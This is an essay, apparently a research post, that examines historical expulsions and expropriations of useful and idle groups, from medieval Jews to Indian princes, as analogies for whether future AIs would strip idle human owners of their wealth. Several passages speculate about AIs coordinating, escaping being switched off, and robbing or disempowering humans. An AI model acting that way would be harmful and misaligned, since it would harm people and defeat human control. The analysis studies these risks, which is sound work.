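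The Spanish in Manila, the capital of the Spanish Philippines, relied on Chinese merchants, craftsmen and food sellers. The Chinese greatly outnumbered the Spanish, who feared them. In October 1603, after a Chinese uprising, Spanish troops with Filipino and Japanese auxiliaries killed most of the Chinese population. Most modern estimates of the dead are between 15,000 and 25,000. Antonio de Morga, a Spanish judge who had left Manila a few months earlier, wrote in his *Sucesos de las Islas Filipinas* (1609) that with the Chinese gone, the city had nothing to eat and no shoes to wear, even at very high prices.

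Chinese ships came back to trade the next year, and the Spanish let new settlers in. Within a generation the Chinese population was as large as it had been before the massacre. In 1639 the Spanish and their allies again killed most of the Chinese.

Morga's remark about the shoes is good evidence that the loss was real and that the Spanish noticed it. But the need for shoemakers did not stop the killing in 1603, and the memory of the shortage did not stop it in 1639. The city's dependence on Chinese shoemakers ensured that new ones would come to Manila, but it did not save those who were killed. Idle owners as a group could not expect even to be invited back, because losing them would not reduce output.

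In Europe, the loss may have been harder to notice. Jedwab and colleagues estimate that towns that persecuted their Jews during the Black Death were about a fifth smaller in later centuries than they would otherwise have been, though this result is only weakly significant. Koyama reports that he and Johnson found in a separate study that cities with Jewish communities grew decidedly faster than others after 1600, but that the communities made little discernible difference to growth in the Middle Ages. A medieval council that expelled its Jews would have missed their loans and taxes, but it might have seen no sign that the town as a whole was worse off.

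### When someone else could do the work

If other people could do a minority's work nearly as well, its neighbours lose little by driving it out, even if the work is valuable. The Reformation allowed economists to separate the effect of doing valuable work from the effect of being hard to replace, because it made Jewish lenders easier to replace in some parts of Germany while changing much less in others.

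Becker and Pascali (2019), in *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict*, followed more than 1,000 German cities over 600 years. Before 1517, the Catholic ban on usury and Jews' higher literacy gave Jews an advantage in moneylending everywhere. They lost this advantage in regions that became Protestant, because Christians there could now compete. Persecutions and anti-Jewish publications then became more common in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones.

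Protestant preaching might have made people more hostile to Jews even without an economic motive. Becker and Pascali partly answer this objection by noting that the change was larger in cities where Jews were already established as moneylenders. Preaching alone should have had much the same effect in cities without Jewish lenders. But cities with Jewish lenders also had more people in debt to them, so sermons against Jews may have been better received there. Still, people had such debts before 1517 too, and after that debtors in Protestant cities could borrow from someone else.

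A minority can even help create its own replacements. Koyama describes work by Pascali on Italy, where the presence of Jewish moneylenders encouraged Catholics to set up charitable lenders called *monti di pietà*. Some economists also attribute England's expulsion of its Jews in 1290 to the arrival of Italian bankers, but Koyama disputes this.

Other expelled groups were productive but easy to replace. The Moriscos, descendants of Spanish Muslims whom Spain expelled in the early seventeenth century, were mostly unskilled farmers, and incomes rose after they left. White farmers in Kenya owned valuable land, but their departure did little economic harm. Jedwab and colleagues mention both cases as consistent with the theory. These cases are weak evidence by themselves, because a fair test would also count replaceable groups that nobody expelled.

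One group of plague towns shows that a replaceable minority was not always in danger. Christian bankers should have made Jewish lenders easy to replace near Florence, Venice and the other great financial centres. Yet the estimates of Jedwab and colleagues imply that few if any of the towns closest to these centres persecuted their Jews, whether the plague killed many people or few. There were only about a dozen such towns, and they may have been peaceful for other reasons.

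A minority's safety also depends on who would have to replace its services. The council of Strasbourg tried to protect the city's Jews during the plague because they were important merchants and lenders. Guild members, who saw them as competitors, joined nobles and artisans in turning against the council, and the government that replaced it destroyed the Jewish community almost at once. In Regensburg, Jews were useful to nearly everyone with power, lending on a large scale to princes, churchmen and the city's merchants, and their community survived.

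In India's medieval ports, Muslim merchants' work was especially hard to copy because they had connections across the Indian Ocean that their Hindu neighbours could not easily build. *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (Jha 2013) compares towns that had been medieval ports with towns that had not. The old ports had more mixed populations, yet they were about five times less prone to Hindu-Muslim riots from 1850 to 1950 and about half as prone from 1950 to 1995.

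These riots came centuries after the trade that Jha thinks made the ports safer. By 1850 Europeans had long ended Muslim dominance of the sea routes, so the merchants' usefulness in the Middle Ages cannot have restrained anyone directly. Jha thinks that the two communities had built local institutions to support their trade, and that these institutions kept the peace after the trade changed. If he is right, the protection a minority gains by being useful can outlast its usefulness. But the long delay also gave other differences between ports and inland towns more time to affect rioting.

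Jha's theory, as Jedwab and colleagues summarise it, requires that a minority's service be hard to copy and hard to seize, and that the majority share in the gains. A Hindu ruler could confiscate a Muslim merchant's ship but not the trust of the merchant's partners in Arabia, and without that trust the ship would earn much less. Philip IV could take over the Jews' loans more easily, because whoever held the loan records could collect the debts.

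Wealth and productivity are poor guides to which minorities were safe, because a rich group has more for others to steal and a productive one may have competitors who want it gone. The groups with the best protection did work that their neighbours needed but could not take over, and even they could lose that protection in a crisis.

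## Why were useful minorities expelled or killed anyway?

Comparisons between hundreds of towns can show whether usefulness raised or lowered a minority's risk of being expelled or killed, but not how a particular ruler came to give up people who paid him. Single cases are better for that, and England is one of the best documented. Its kings kept unusually exact accounts of what their Jewish subjects could pay.

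### England, 1290

In the middle of the thirteenth century, England had between 3,000 and 5,000 Jews in a population of about four million, and a few of them were very rich lenders. Koyama (2010), in *The political economy of expulsion*, describes how the crown drew income from their lending. Henry II seized the estates of rich moneylenders when they died, and the richest, Aaron of Lincoln, left about £100,000 in 1186. In the same decade the crown set up an office called the Exchequer of the Jewry to tax Jewish loans.

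In 1190 a mob at York massacred the city's Jews, apparently to burn the records of what people owed them. From 1194 lenders therefore had to register every loan. Officials kept the contracts in locked chests, and two Christians and two Jews held the keys. This made it much harder to escape a debt by killing the lender, and royal officers helped lenders to collect. But the king could now see from the chests how much each lender owned, and he could demand a tax called a tallage at any time and at any rate.

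A king strong enough to protect lenders can also rob them, so they have little reason to believe his promises. Olson's stationary bandit has the same problem, and Koyama treats the Exchequer as a partial solution. A steady income from lending at least gave the king a motive to keep the lenders in business. This worked for some years. In the 1230s Henry III usually demanded about £3,000 at a time and gave the Jewish community several years to pay. Then he went to war abroad, and Parliament refused him new taxes. He demanded £13,333 in 1241 and another £40,000 in 1244, before the Jews had finished paying the first sum.

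Lenders who needed cash immediately could no longer let borrowers pay late. They called in some loans early and sold others cheaply to courtiers, who quickly took the land that secured them. Small landowners lost their estates and turned against the Exchequer. During the civil war of the 1260s, rebels massacred Jews in London, Worcester and Canterbury and broke open the chests that held loan records. The surviving lenders had less money to lend, so the king had less to tax.

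Jews could not leave the country because Henry had forbidden it. Elias of London's usefulness gave the king a reason to hold him captive, and when Elias escaped with his own loan contracts, the king prosecuted him for carrying off royal property.

Edward I, who became king in 1272, inherited a much poorer Jewish community. Ovrut's *Edward I and the Expulsion of the Jews* (1977) reports that the loan contracts in the Norwich chest were worth more than £4,400 in 1239 and about £590 in 1290. By his figures, the average yearly tallage demanded by the crown fell from about an eighth of royal revenue under Henry to about 4 per cent under Edward, and the crown often collected less than it demanded. Rokéaḥ's *A Hospitaller and the Jews* describes an order of December 1273 that sent Jews to the main town of each shire and threatened any who left with the loss of life or limb. The purpose was probably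 to make it easier to collect a new tallage, from which officials hoped to raise £16,667 but got about £3,000.

In 1275 Edward banned Jewish moneylending, and Parliament gave him a duty on exported wool in exchange. Many Jews kept lending because they could not easily enter other trades. In 1278 and 1279 royal courts executed at least 269 Jews for clipping and counterfeiting coins. Rokéaḥ thinks only a few may have been guilty. If the community then numbered about 3,000, the courts killed roughly one in eleven.

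Edward I returned from Gascony in 1289 owing his Italian bankers £110,000. After months of negotiation, Parliament granted him a tax worth £116,346, and he ordered every Jew to leave England by 1 November 1290. According to teaching material from the National Archives, he agreed to the expulsion in exchange for the tax, and the University of Oxford's *Why were the Jews expelled from England in 1290?* describes the same bargain. The table's figures come from Koyama, Ovrut and Rokéaḥ.

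| What the king gave up or received | Amount |
|---|---|
| Average tallage demanded per year, 1233–57 | £4,667 |
| Average tallage demanded per year, 1271–90 | £1,667 |
| Tallage collected per year, 1272–75 | £1,200–£1,500 |
| Debts he took over in 1290 and mostly never collected | £20,000 |
| Tax that Parliament granted in 1290 | £116,346 |

The tax was worth about seventy years of the tallage that Edward was giving up. This exaggerates his gain, because Parliament might have granted some of the money anyway. But at 12 per cent, the interest rate used in the calculation about Philip IV of France, tallage of £1,667 a year for ever was worth only about £14,000. Edward therefore gained if the expulsion secured even an eighth of the grant.

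Ovrut doubts that falling revenue alone can explain the expulsion. A king who needed money so badly had good reason to keep even a small income, and he could have seized what the Jews still owned without expelling them. Koyama argues that Edward needed to make a believable promise not to bring back the Exchequer, which he could do as long as Jews remained in England. Landowners hated the Exchequer because the king used it to tax them indirectly, through their debts, without asking Parliament. Edward also had a reputation for breaking his word, and in 1285 he had openly considered making Jewish lending legal again.

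If Koyama is right, the Jews were expelled for two reasons. Henry's demands had ruined the richest lenders, so Edward had little to lose by giving the community up. And Parliament insisted on expulsion because the Jews might become useful to the king again. Whether usefulness protects a minority depends on who benefits. If a minority helps a ruler do without his other subjects' consent, those subjects have a reason to get rid of it.

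Edward might have expelled the Jews for a large enough payment even if they had been much richer and his revenue from them had not declined. Discounted at 12 per cent, a permanent income of £4,667 a year, the level in Henry's time, would have been worth about £39,000, a third of what Parliament granted in 1290.

### Workers kept back

Other persecutors have spared only the members of a group whose work they needed. In the spring of 1940 the German occupiers of Poland shut about 160,000 Jews into a ghetto in Łódź. Christopher Browning (2004), in *The Origins of the Final Solution*, describes how German officials disagreed about what to do when the people inside had nothing left to sell for food. Some officials, whom Browning calls attritionists, were content to let them starve. The productionists wanted to put them to work so that the ghetto would pay for its own food. The productionists won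 that autumn, though both sides still regarded the ghetto as temporary.

Chaim Rumkowski, the German-appointed head of the Jewish administration in the Łódź ghetto, hoped to save its people by making them indispensable. Workshops made uniforms and other goods for the German army. Between January and May 1942 the Germans took about 55,000 people to the killing centre at Chełmno. In September they took about 15,000 more, mainly children under ten, people over 65 and the sick. Most of those who remained were workers. They stayed in Łódź for nearly two more years, by which time the Germans had destroyed the other large ghettos in occupied Poland.

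In the summer of 1944, as the Soviet army approached, the SS emptied the ghetto and sent most of its remaining 75,000 or so people to Auschwitz. Nobody had replaced the workers, and German armaments officials had wanted to keep them, but the leaders who made the decision cared more about killing Jews than about what the workshops produced. Several thousand of the people deported that summer survived the war, while almost nobody returned from Chełmno, so the extra two years did save lives. The Soviet army reached Łódź in January 1945. If it had arrived six months earlier, Rumkowski's policy might have saved tens of thousands of people.

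Some German specialists in Czechoslovakia fared better after the Second World War. The government expelled about three million Germans but kept many miners, glassmakers, textile workers and other skilled people, along with their families, because industry could not easily run without them. It planned to keep most of them only until Czechs had learned their jobs. Some wanted to follow their relatives to Germany but had to stay, much as Henry III's lenders did.

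The mass transports ended late in 1946. In 1950 about 160,000 people in the Czech lands still gave their nationality as German, including specialists and people married to Czechs. In 1953 the state made citizens of those who remained. Many of the specialists were useful only temporarily, but they were able to stay because the expulsions stopped while their work was still needed.

If humans kept some economically necessary jobs for a few decades, those jobs might likewise protect them until laws or AIs' attitudes became more favourable. This would help human owners who did not work only if the AIs treated humans as a single group. In the Łódź ghetto in September 1942, the Germans distinguished workers from others, deporting the children and the old and leaving the workers.

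### Expulsion at a loss

Rulers have also expelled people whose work they still needed. From 1609 Philip III of Spain expelled about 300,000 Moriscos, whose families earlier rulers had forced to become Christians. They had been about a third of the population in the kingdom of Valencia, where many nobles lived on the rents they paid. The decree for Valencia allowed six households in every hundred to stay, so that they could look after the sugar mills, the rice harvest and the irrigation channels and teach the settlers who would replace them, but hardly any stayed.

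That clause shows that the government knew what it was about to lose. It went ahead because it doubted the Moriscos were real Christians and feared they would help Spain's Muslim enemies. It also gave the nobles the land and goods the Moriscos left behind. The nobles had the most to lose from the expulsion, and this made them less likely to resist it.

Eric Chaney and Richard Hornbeck (2016), in *Dynamics in the Malthusian Economy*, found that after the expulsion from Valencia, output in the former Morisco districts recovered much sooner than population did. Output per person therefore stayed higher for generations, as one would expect if other farmers could easily replace the Moriscos. But landlords' income depended on total rent, not output per person, and many lost a great deal in the first years. The expulsion is therefore a good example of a ruler accepting a heavy immediate loss, but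 a weaker example of a ruler expelling people whom nobody else could replace.

The Asians of Uganda were much harder to replace. In August 1972 the country's military ruler, Idi Amin, gave them 90 days to leave. They made up about 1 per cent of the population but owned most of its larger shops, factories and trading firms. More than 50,000 of them left. The government took over more than 5,000 businesses, farms and estates, and many went to soldiers and other supporters of Amin. Goods soon ran short, and manufacturing output fell steeply over the rest of the decade, although Amin's violent and chaotic rule would have damaged it anyway.

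Amin gained property to hand out to the army, on which his power depended. A healthy economy would have paid him more over twenty years, but he had come to power in a coup and could lose it in another. When a ruler's time horizon is that short, Thompson's inequality favours seizing a business even if the seizure ruins it.

Many of the Ugandan firms failed because their owners had also run them. A soldier who took over a shop did not know its suppliers and could not get credit from them. Seizing an automated company would not do this damage, so it would be even more tempting.

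### What historians doubt

The economists' explanation of the Jewish expulsions assumes that medieval Jews filled a special economic role. Julie Mell (2017) rejects that assumption in *The Myth of the Medieval Jewish Moneylender*. She argues that most Jews were never professional moneylenders, that Christians also lent a great deal, and that modern scholars took the idea of a Jewish economic function from nineteenth-century German writers. If she is right, rulers are unlikely to have tolerated Jews in general for their moneylending, or to have expelled them because they had stopped lending.

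Some of the evidence Koyama cites supports her. Three people paid half of a large English tallage, and by the 1270s the great majority of English Jews were poor. Koyama also accepts that not every moneylender was Jewish.

An economist could reply that a king does not need every member of a community to be useful. English kings taxed the Jews as a group, so three lenders who could pay half of a tallage gave the king enough reason to protect the rest. This makes the theory fit the English case, but it also makes the protection look even weaker, because thousands of people who had never lent much depended on a few rich families. After the king had ruined those families, the whole community lost their homes.

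*No return* (Dorin 2022) puts more weight on ideas. Foreign Christians also lent money professionally in much of western Europe, and they too faced repeated threats of expulsion. Dorin argues that from the twelfth century onwards people came to associate usury with expulsion, and that rulers copied the practice and adapted it to new purposes. The Second Council of Lyon made the expulsion of foreign usurers church law in 1274, although many bishops evaded the rule. On this account, lenders were expelled for the same service that made them useful, so being better at it would not have made them safer.

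Koyama has two good replies to religious explanations. First, English Christians had been hostile to Jews for generations, so hostility does not explain why Edward expelled them in 1290 rather than earlier. Second, Henry III banned Jews from leaving and treated their departure as theft, but a king who wanted a country without Jews should have been glad to see them go. The first reply works less well against Dorin, because the council's rule was only sixteen years old in 1290. Ideas about usury may have made expulsion an acceptable request for Parliament to make, while the king's debts determined when he agreed to it.

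*Plague, Politics, and Pogroms*, by Finley and Koyama, suggests another reason why usefulness failed to protect minorities. It compares violence against Jews during the Black Death under different kinds of ruler in the Holy Roman Empire, a patchwork of territories covering much of central Europe. The violence was worse in places governed by archbishops, bishops or self-governing imperial cities than in places governed by the emperor or secular princes. Finley and Koyama attribute this to competition between authorities for the income from Jewish moneylending, which left Jewish communities exposed in a crisis.

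Thompson expects competition to have the opposite effect on AIs, since people whom one AI robbed could move their work to another's territory. The difference may depend on who receives the future income. A ruler who alone taxes a community, and expects to keep doing so, loses money when a mob destroys it. If several rulers claim the same taxes, each bears only part of the loss, and none may be willing to pay for soldiers to protect the community. Competition between AIs would protect people who could choose which AI to work with, but could endanger people whom several AIs claimed the right to tax.

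Later expulsions in the Empire are harder to explain by mobs or weak rulers, because they were deliberate policy. *Contexts of State Violence* (Doten-Snitker 2020) studies the official edicts by which princes, lords and town councils expelled Jews from towns. In a later study of more than 500 territories between 1385 and 1520, Doten-Snitker finds that rulers had strong religious and material reasons not to expel their Jews, yet expulsions became much more common in the fifteenth century. Her statistical models support the explanation that changes in theology gave expulsion a new political value, and that governments adopted it when their political and economic circumstances made it attractive. The models do not support the explanation that governments learned from each other's experience.

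This is compatible with both historians' and economists' explanations. A group's usefulness gave a ruler a reason not to expel it. But he could also gain support, money or a reputation for piety by expelling it, and sometimes he gained more than he lost. Economists can include all of these gains in a ruler's calculation. But if they include every possible motive, the theory fits any decision he might have made and no longer predicts that useful people will be safer.

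### Protection against a colder calculator

Being useful never reliably protected minorities. Henry III ruined lenders he depended on, and Amin expelled the people who ran much of Uganda's trade. Losing that protection should therefore worry human owners less than the argument's first step suggests.

But losing their usefulness still made matters worse for minorities in some of these cases. Edward lost little revenue by expelling the English Jews because they had little left for him to tax, and in September 1942 the Germans in Łódź deported the people who could not work. Both cases fit the argument, although neither group was in the position of idle owners. The English lenders stopped being useful because the king took their capital, whereas idle human owners would still have capital worth stealing. Nobles and other groups that kept drawing rents or stipends after their work had ended are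 a closer comparison.

AIs might have none of the motives behind the other failures. Philip III feared a religious minority, the Nazi leadership wanted Jews dead regardless of what Germany lost by killing them, and Amin had an army to reward. A patient AI that cared only about resources would not have emptied the Łódź workshops while they were still worth more to it than they cost to run. If usefulness would protect humans from such an AI more reliably than it protected minorities from other people, losing their usefulness would also matter more than the human record suggests.

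## What happened to owners who no longer did anything useful?

Many French nobles of the eighteenth century lived partly on payments for work their families no longer did. In the Middle Ages a lord kept order in his district, judged its disputes and helped the weak, and the peasants owed him fees and labour. By the 1780s royal officials and elected villagers did nearly all of this work, but peasants still paid the lord when they sold land, took goods to market or ground their grain, usually at his mill.

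In *The State of Society in France Before the Revolution of 1789* (1856), Tocqueville uses these nobles to explain why the revolution to abolish feudalism began in France. Feudal burdens were much heavier in Germany, where some peasants worked for their lord three days a week and could not leave his land. Tocqueville thinks people had put up with a governing nobility much as they put up with a government, because they got security in return. After the French nobles stopped governing, people owed the same payments but got nothing in return. English landowners collected some similar dues, but they still ran the countryside, and by his account the English hardly noticed the dues. In a later chapter, *Showing that the Revolution Proceeded Naturally from the Existing State of France*, he writes that French feudalism had kept everything that could irritate people and lost everything that could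 protect them.

The nobles' idleness is half of Tocqueville's explanation, and the other half is that French peasants had become landowners. A tenant who owes a tithe can subtract it from his rent, but a peasant who owns his field bears the cost himself. Tocqueville notes that revolutionary feeling spread fastest in the parts of Germany along the Rhine where peasants owned land. An AI that earned wages and owned property, as in Assadi's imagined economy, would be in a similar position if it had to pay rent or interest to humans.

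Tocqueville compares only a few countries, and German serfs may have stayed quiet because their lords could punish them, not because they found their lords useful. But his account fits what the revolution took fairly well. In August 1789 the National Assembly ended some of the dues outright and told peasants to buy their way out of the rest. Many stopped paying, and in 1793 a later assembly cancelled what remained without compensation. Nobles who stayed in France and avoided prosecution often kept their land. Revolutionary courts sentenced roughly 17,000 people to death during the Terror. About 1,200 of them were nobles, and the nobility numbered more than 100,000.

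Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had fled Nazi Germany, turned Tocqueville's explanation into a general rule in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). She argues that people resent wealth without a visible function more than they resent exploitation or oppression, since an oppressor at least keeps some kind of order. She applies the rule to the Jews of western and central Europe. On her account, antisemitism was at its worst after they had lost their public functions and influence and had only their wealth left.

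This is a poor description of most of the people concerned. German Jews in 1933 were mainly shopkeepers, clerks, doctors and other working people, and most of the Jews the Nazis later murdered lived further east and were far from rich. Arendt herself warns that loss of power explains little about either the catastrophe or the French Revolution. Still, her rule contradicts the common belief that people hate a group mainly for being powerful.

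### Would AIs resent idle owners?

Nobody knows whether AIs would have anything like resentment. AIs that learn from human writing might pick up the common dislike of people who get something for nothing. They might also pick up the view that stealing is wrong, which appears in human writing at least as often.

An AI without resentment could still notice that payments to an idle owner buy nothing. Anger adds a willingness to act. A French peasant who burned his lord's records risked hanging and gained only his own share of the saving. A calculating peasant would have left the burning to his neighbours, but angry peasants did it anyway. AIs that could make reliable agreements with one another would not need anger to act together. Governments don't need it either, because they can cancel thousands of claims with one law, and several have done so more because of budgets than hatred.

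### Japan's samurai, 1873–76

The samurai were Japan's hereditary warriors, about 5 per cent of the population. After two and a half centuries of peace, many held minor official posts and others did very little. A revolution in 1868 brought to power a government led by lower-ranking samurai, which soon had to pay the stipends that samurai families inherited. *The Samurai Bond* (Basco and Tang, 2023) reports that stipends took between a quarter and a third of government spending in the 1870s. In 1873 the government introduced conscription, so it no longer needed the samurai to fight.

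According to Sakeda and Akita's *The Samurai Disestablished*, from December 1873 a samurai with a small stipend could choose to exchange it for six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds. Nearly 95,000 did so within three years. In 1876 the government made the exchange compulsory and paid only in bonds.

The new terms were far harder on the rich. People with the largest stipends received bonds worth five years' income at 5 per cent interest, which paid a quarter of their old stipend each year. Those with the smallest received bonds worth up to fourteen years' income at 7 per cent, which paid up to 98 per cent. Inflation soon reduced what these fixed payments would buy. The bonds and earlier payments together cost 210 million yen, nearly half of Japan's national income in 1876, and the government repaid the last bonds by 1906.

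Some samurai rioted, and in 1877 a large rebellion broke out in the south-west. The conscript army put it down within the year. That army had made the samurai unnecessary as soldiers and also gave the government the means to defeat them. Full automation could have both effects if the machines that replaced human workers could also replace human soldiers.

Yamada (2021), in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, argues that the government found places for samurai with money or skills in the new administration, schools, banks and companies, and let many others fall into poverty. He thinks the leaders calculated that only the able could organise a successful revolt. The favoured samurai therefore gained from being dangerous as well as useful. Once AIs did all the work, people could no longer earn a place by being good at running a school or a bank, though they might still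 get one by being good at organising a revolt.

Paying in bonds also helped the state, because new banks could use the bonds as capital. By Basco and Tang's figures, the number of these banks rose from 6 to 153 in three years, and former samurai and nobles supplied about three quarters of the capital. The country was short of banks, so the state had a reason to compensate idle people instead of just cutting them off. A population of AIs that already managed its own finances would not have this reason to compensate idle humans.

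A few samurai wanted the stipends to end. Abei Iwane, a former official from the north, petitioned in 1874 to give up his own. He complained that anyone who lives on unearned income for a day deprives the country of a day's labour, and he accused the local governor of obstructing him. Sakeda and Akita call him unusual. Only 10 to 20 per cent of the samurai in his area were willing to give up theirs.

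### India's princes, 1970–71

When the British left India in 1947, hundreds of princes still ruled their own states. Over the next two years nearly all merged their states with India. In return the new government promised each major ruler a tax-free yearly payment called a privy purse, and the constitution of 1950 guaranteed it. By 1970 the purses cost about 48 million rupees a year for some 280 rulers, less than a tenth of a rupee per Indian.

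Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government tried to abolish the purses in September 1970. Its bill passed the lower house of parliament but failed in the upper house by less than one vote. The president then stopped recognising the princes as rulers. CaseMine, a legal database, reproduces his order of 6 September to the ruler of Gwalior, which ended the ruler's payments at once.

The ruler of Gwalior sued, and on 15 December the Supreme Court struck down the president's orders. Shah and ten other judges decided the case, *H. H. Maharajadhiraja Madhav Rao Jiwaji ... vs Union Of India* (Shah, 1970). *Judgement on Derecog. of Princes Order* (Parliament of India, 1970) records that one member of the lower house protested that day that Parliament and the people wanted the purses gone, and that another member called this absolute nonsense.

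The election of March 1971 settled the dispute. Gandhi won more than two thirds of the seats in the lower house, and in December *The Constitution (Twenty-Sixth Amendment) Act, 1971* (Parliament of India, 1971) abolished every right to a privy purse without providing compensation. Her official statement of reasons objected to "special privileges unrelated to any current functions and social purposes", which is close to Arendt's idea of wealth without visible function.

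Some of the princes' heirs went back to court, arguing that the purses were the price India had agreed to pay for their states. The Supreme Court of India upheld the abolition in *Raghunathrao Ganpatrao Etc. Etc. v. Union of India* (1993). One judge wrote that the state can always revoke such a guarantee in the public interest. He accepted that this might leave one side of a fair bargain unpaid, but thought the people's will to build an equal society came first.

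The princes had already given India something of great value, their states, and the privy purses were a debt for that, like the debt owed to a medieval lender for old loans. When India stopped paying, the princes did not get their states back. Human shareholders whose savings had paid for the first AIs would be in much the same position.

The constitution did protect the princes for a time, because the government needed a two-thirds majority to amend it and stop paying them, and winning that majority took more than a year. The amendment did not touch the princes' palaces, jewels or shares, although taxes and limits on landholding took much from many of them. Several turned their palaces into hotels, and others had long careers in parliament. Losing the purse mattered most to minor princes who had little else.

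### China's businessmen and landlords

The Chinese communists treated landlords much more harshly than business owners. In the land reform that followed the communist victory in 1949, landlords lost their land without payment. Estimates of how many were killed range from several hundred thousand to two million or more. Factory owners kept their firms for several more years. *The Common Program of the People's Republic of China 1949-1954* explains that private business kept production going and preserved skills that the new state needed.

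By the end of 1956 nearly all of China's surviving private firms had become joint enterprises under state control. About 1.1 million former owners received "fixed interest" of 5 per cent a year on the officially assessed value of their shares. The assessed total was about 2.4 billion yuan, so this cost the state some 120 million yuan a year. The government first promised seven years of payments, then extended them, and stopped them in September 1966 as the Cultural Revolution began. By then the owners had received a little over half of the assessed value, and the state never paid the rest.

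Many of these owners still worked. *The Common Program of the People's Republic of China 1949-1954* describes how joint ownership turned private owners into salaried managers. In July 1956 Chen Yun, who directed economic policy, gave a speech printed in his *Selected Works* under the title "Making use of capitalists and their representatives". The interest these owners received was partly a payment for their cooperation during the takeover. Landlords whose tenants already farmed the land had no such cooperation to offer.

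The contrast supports the argument about usefulness, but the communists also had political reasons for treating landlords and businessmen differently. Their revolution had grown in the countryside, and attacking landlords won them the support of the poor peasants who received the land. They had also courted some businessmen as allies since the 1940s, but still did not trust them after they gave up their property. Mizuha (2023), a Japanese study of one such businessman in Shanghai, notes that these "national capitalists" ceased to exist as an economic class in 1956 but that the party went on controlling them, most severely in the campaign against "rightists" in 1957.

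### Rentiers and experts in Soviet Russia

Soviet Russia's laws distinguished between idle and useful people. Its constitution of July 1918 took the vote from anyone who lived on unearned income, such as interest, business profits or rent. Under the wartime system called war communism, such people also came last for food. The government had already cancelled the old empire's bonds in February, and it offered replacements only to people of modest means who held no more than 10,000 roubles' worth.

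In April 1918 Lenin proposed paying very high salaries to "bourgeois specialists", meaning engineers, scientists and managers trained before the revolution. He imagined hiring a thousand of the best at 25,000 roubles a year each, and was willing to spend up to four times that total if bonuses and foreign experts required it. He admitted this was a compromise with socialist principles, but he thought the economy could not recover without the specialists. They were as bourgeois as the bondholders, and many had probably owned bonds themselves.

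This is the clearest case of one regime treating people from the same class differently according to what they could still do. The division was not exact, because the constitution also took the vote from private traders, employers and clergy, many of whom worked hard. The favourable treatment of specialists did not last. In 1928 a court tried 53 mining engineers and technicians from the Shakhty district for sabotage on largely invented evidence, and the state executed five of them. Arrests of specialists multiplied over the next three years, while the government rushed to train its own engineers.

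The Soviet government also attacked people whose work it badly needed. In 1930 and 1931 it deported about 1.8 million peasants whom it called kulaks, many of them among the country's more productive farmers, and a famine followed. In 1936, when hardly anyone in the country could still live on rents or dividends, a new constitution gave the vote back to the people who had lost it in 1918.

### Rich citizens of the Gulf

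The small oil and gas states of the Persian Gulf are the best modern example of idle owners who are safe. Citizens make up little more than a tenth of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and about a third in Kuwait. Foreigners do most of the work in private companies. Most citizens with jobs work for the state, which pays them largely from oil and gas revenue. It also provides cheap fuel, free schooling and help with housing. Many of these employees do useful work, but their incomes depend much more on oil than on what they produce.

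The foreign workers could not easily take this wealth. Citizens control the police, the army and the courts, and they decide who may live in the country. A worker's right to stay usually depends on a job, so the state can deport people who organise strikes. The workers also come from many countries, and most plan to go home. Human owners would have this kind of protection only while they could switch off or expel the AIs that worked for them, and under the argument's assumptions they could not.

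The ruling families do not need other citizens' taxes but still share a great deal with them, partly out of kinship and tribal loyalty. They also want citizens to staff the security forces and to have no reason to revolt. These states are a counterexample to a strong reading of *The Intelligence Curse*, because they live on resource income and yet spend heavily on their people. But their rulers belong to the same society as the citizens and would have good reason to fear them if the payments stopped. AIs might have neither loyalty to human owners nor fear of them.

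Kuwait also shows how the protection can fail. In August 1990 Iraq, a much stronger neighbour, invaded and annexed it. The Kuwaitis could not have won their country back alone, but an American-led coalition drove the Iraqis out in February 1991. The allies cared about the oil and about what would happen if states could take over their neighbours. Human owners facing hostile AIs would need a similarly powerful ally, which would probably have to be another group of AIs.

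After the Gulf War, Kuwait pushed out workers it needed, while citizens living on oil revenue kept their place. About 400,000 Palestinians had lived there before the Iraqi invasion, including many teachers, engineers and civil servants. Most fled during the occupation or left under pressure afterwards, because the Palestinian leadership had seemed to side with Iraq.

### British landowners

In the 1870s about 7,000 families owned four fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. Cheap grain from America then pushed down farm prices and rents, and industry had long been creating larger fortunes than farming. The landowners also lost political power when many farm workers gained the vote in 1884 and when the House of Lords, where great landowners sat by inheritance, lost its power to block most laws in 1911. Yet no British government seized the estates as the Chinese communists did.

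Some landowners even sold on generous terms. In Ireland, after decades of conflict between landlords and tenants, a 1903 law lent tenants the money to buy their farms and paid landlords a bonus for selling. Coal royalties are a closer parallel to the income of idle human owners. A family that owned the coal under its land received a payment for every ton a mining company dug up, without doing any work. In 1938 Parliament nationalised the coal for £66.45 million, equal to fifteen years of royalties.

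Several things protected the landowners. They sat in both houses of Parliament while it passed the laws that determined how quickly they would decline. Their families had married into banking and industry, so the new rich were often their relatives. British courts protected all kinds of property, and by the twentieth century many voters owned a house or had savings. Most of these protections depended on landowners belonging to the same society as the people who replaced them.

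The landowners still lost a great deal through taxation. The top rate of tax on estates at death rose from 8 per cent in 1894 to 80 per cent in 1949. Families could avoid much of it by making gifts early enough, but an 80 per cent tax is hard to distinguish from a partial seizure, especially since it came after they had lost the power to block it.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge uses the landed aristocracy to show that owners can lose their dominance while the law still protects their property. When industry began to grow, aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the capital, and railways, canals and factories needed enormous investments, so the aristocrats should have been able to take most of the gains. Millidge thinks they failed partly because they no longer understood what they owned. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield,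 so he could charge a rent that left the tenant little more than a living. He could not tell how much a cotton mill would earn on the same land, and if he asked too much, the mill owner could rent from someone else. Shareholders already know less about their companies than the managers do, and Millidge expects this problem to become much worse when the managers are AIs.

Matthew Barnett, who argues for giving AIs legal freedoms, accepts this history but finds it reassuring. Many aristocrats invested in industry and profited from it. Others did nothing and still often ended up better off, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. He thinks humans could likewise hold a tiny share of a vastly richer world and be better off as individuals. Millidge largely agrees about living standards, and points out that a modestly rich person today has comforts that a powerful lord lacked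 several centuries ago. They disagree mainly about whether humans should accept the loss of control.

Barnett's comparison cannot show that humans would keep their property, because he applies it only to a peaceful change in which AIs do not steal human wealth. Aristocrats could also become useful again in a way that idle human owners could not, since a landowner's son could become a banker, an engineer or a politician. Barnett suggests that people might adapt by uploading their minds to computers or improving their intelligence, but this would need technology that does not yet exist.

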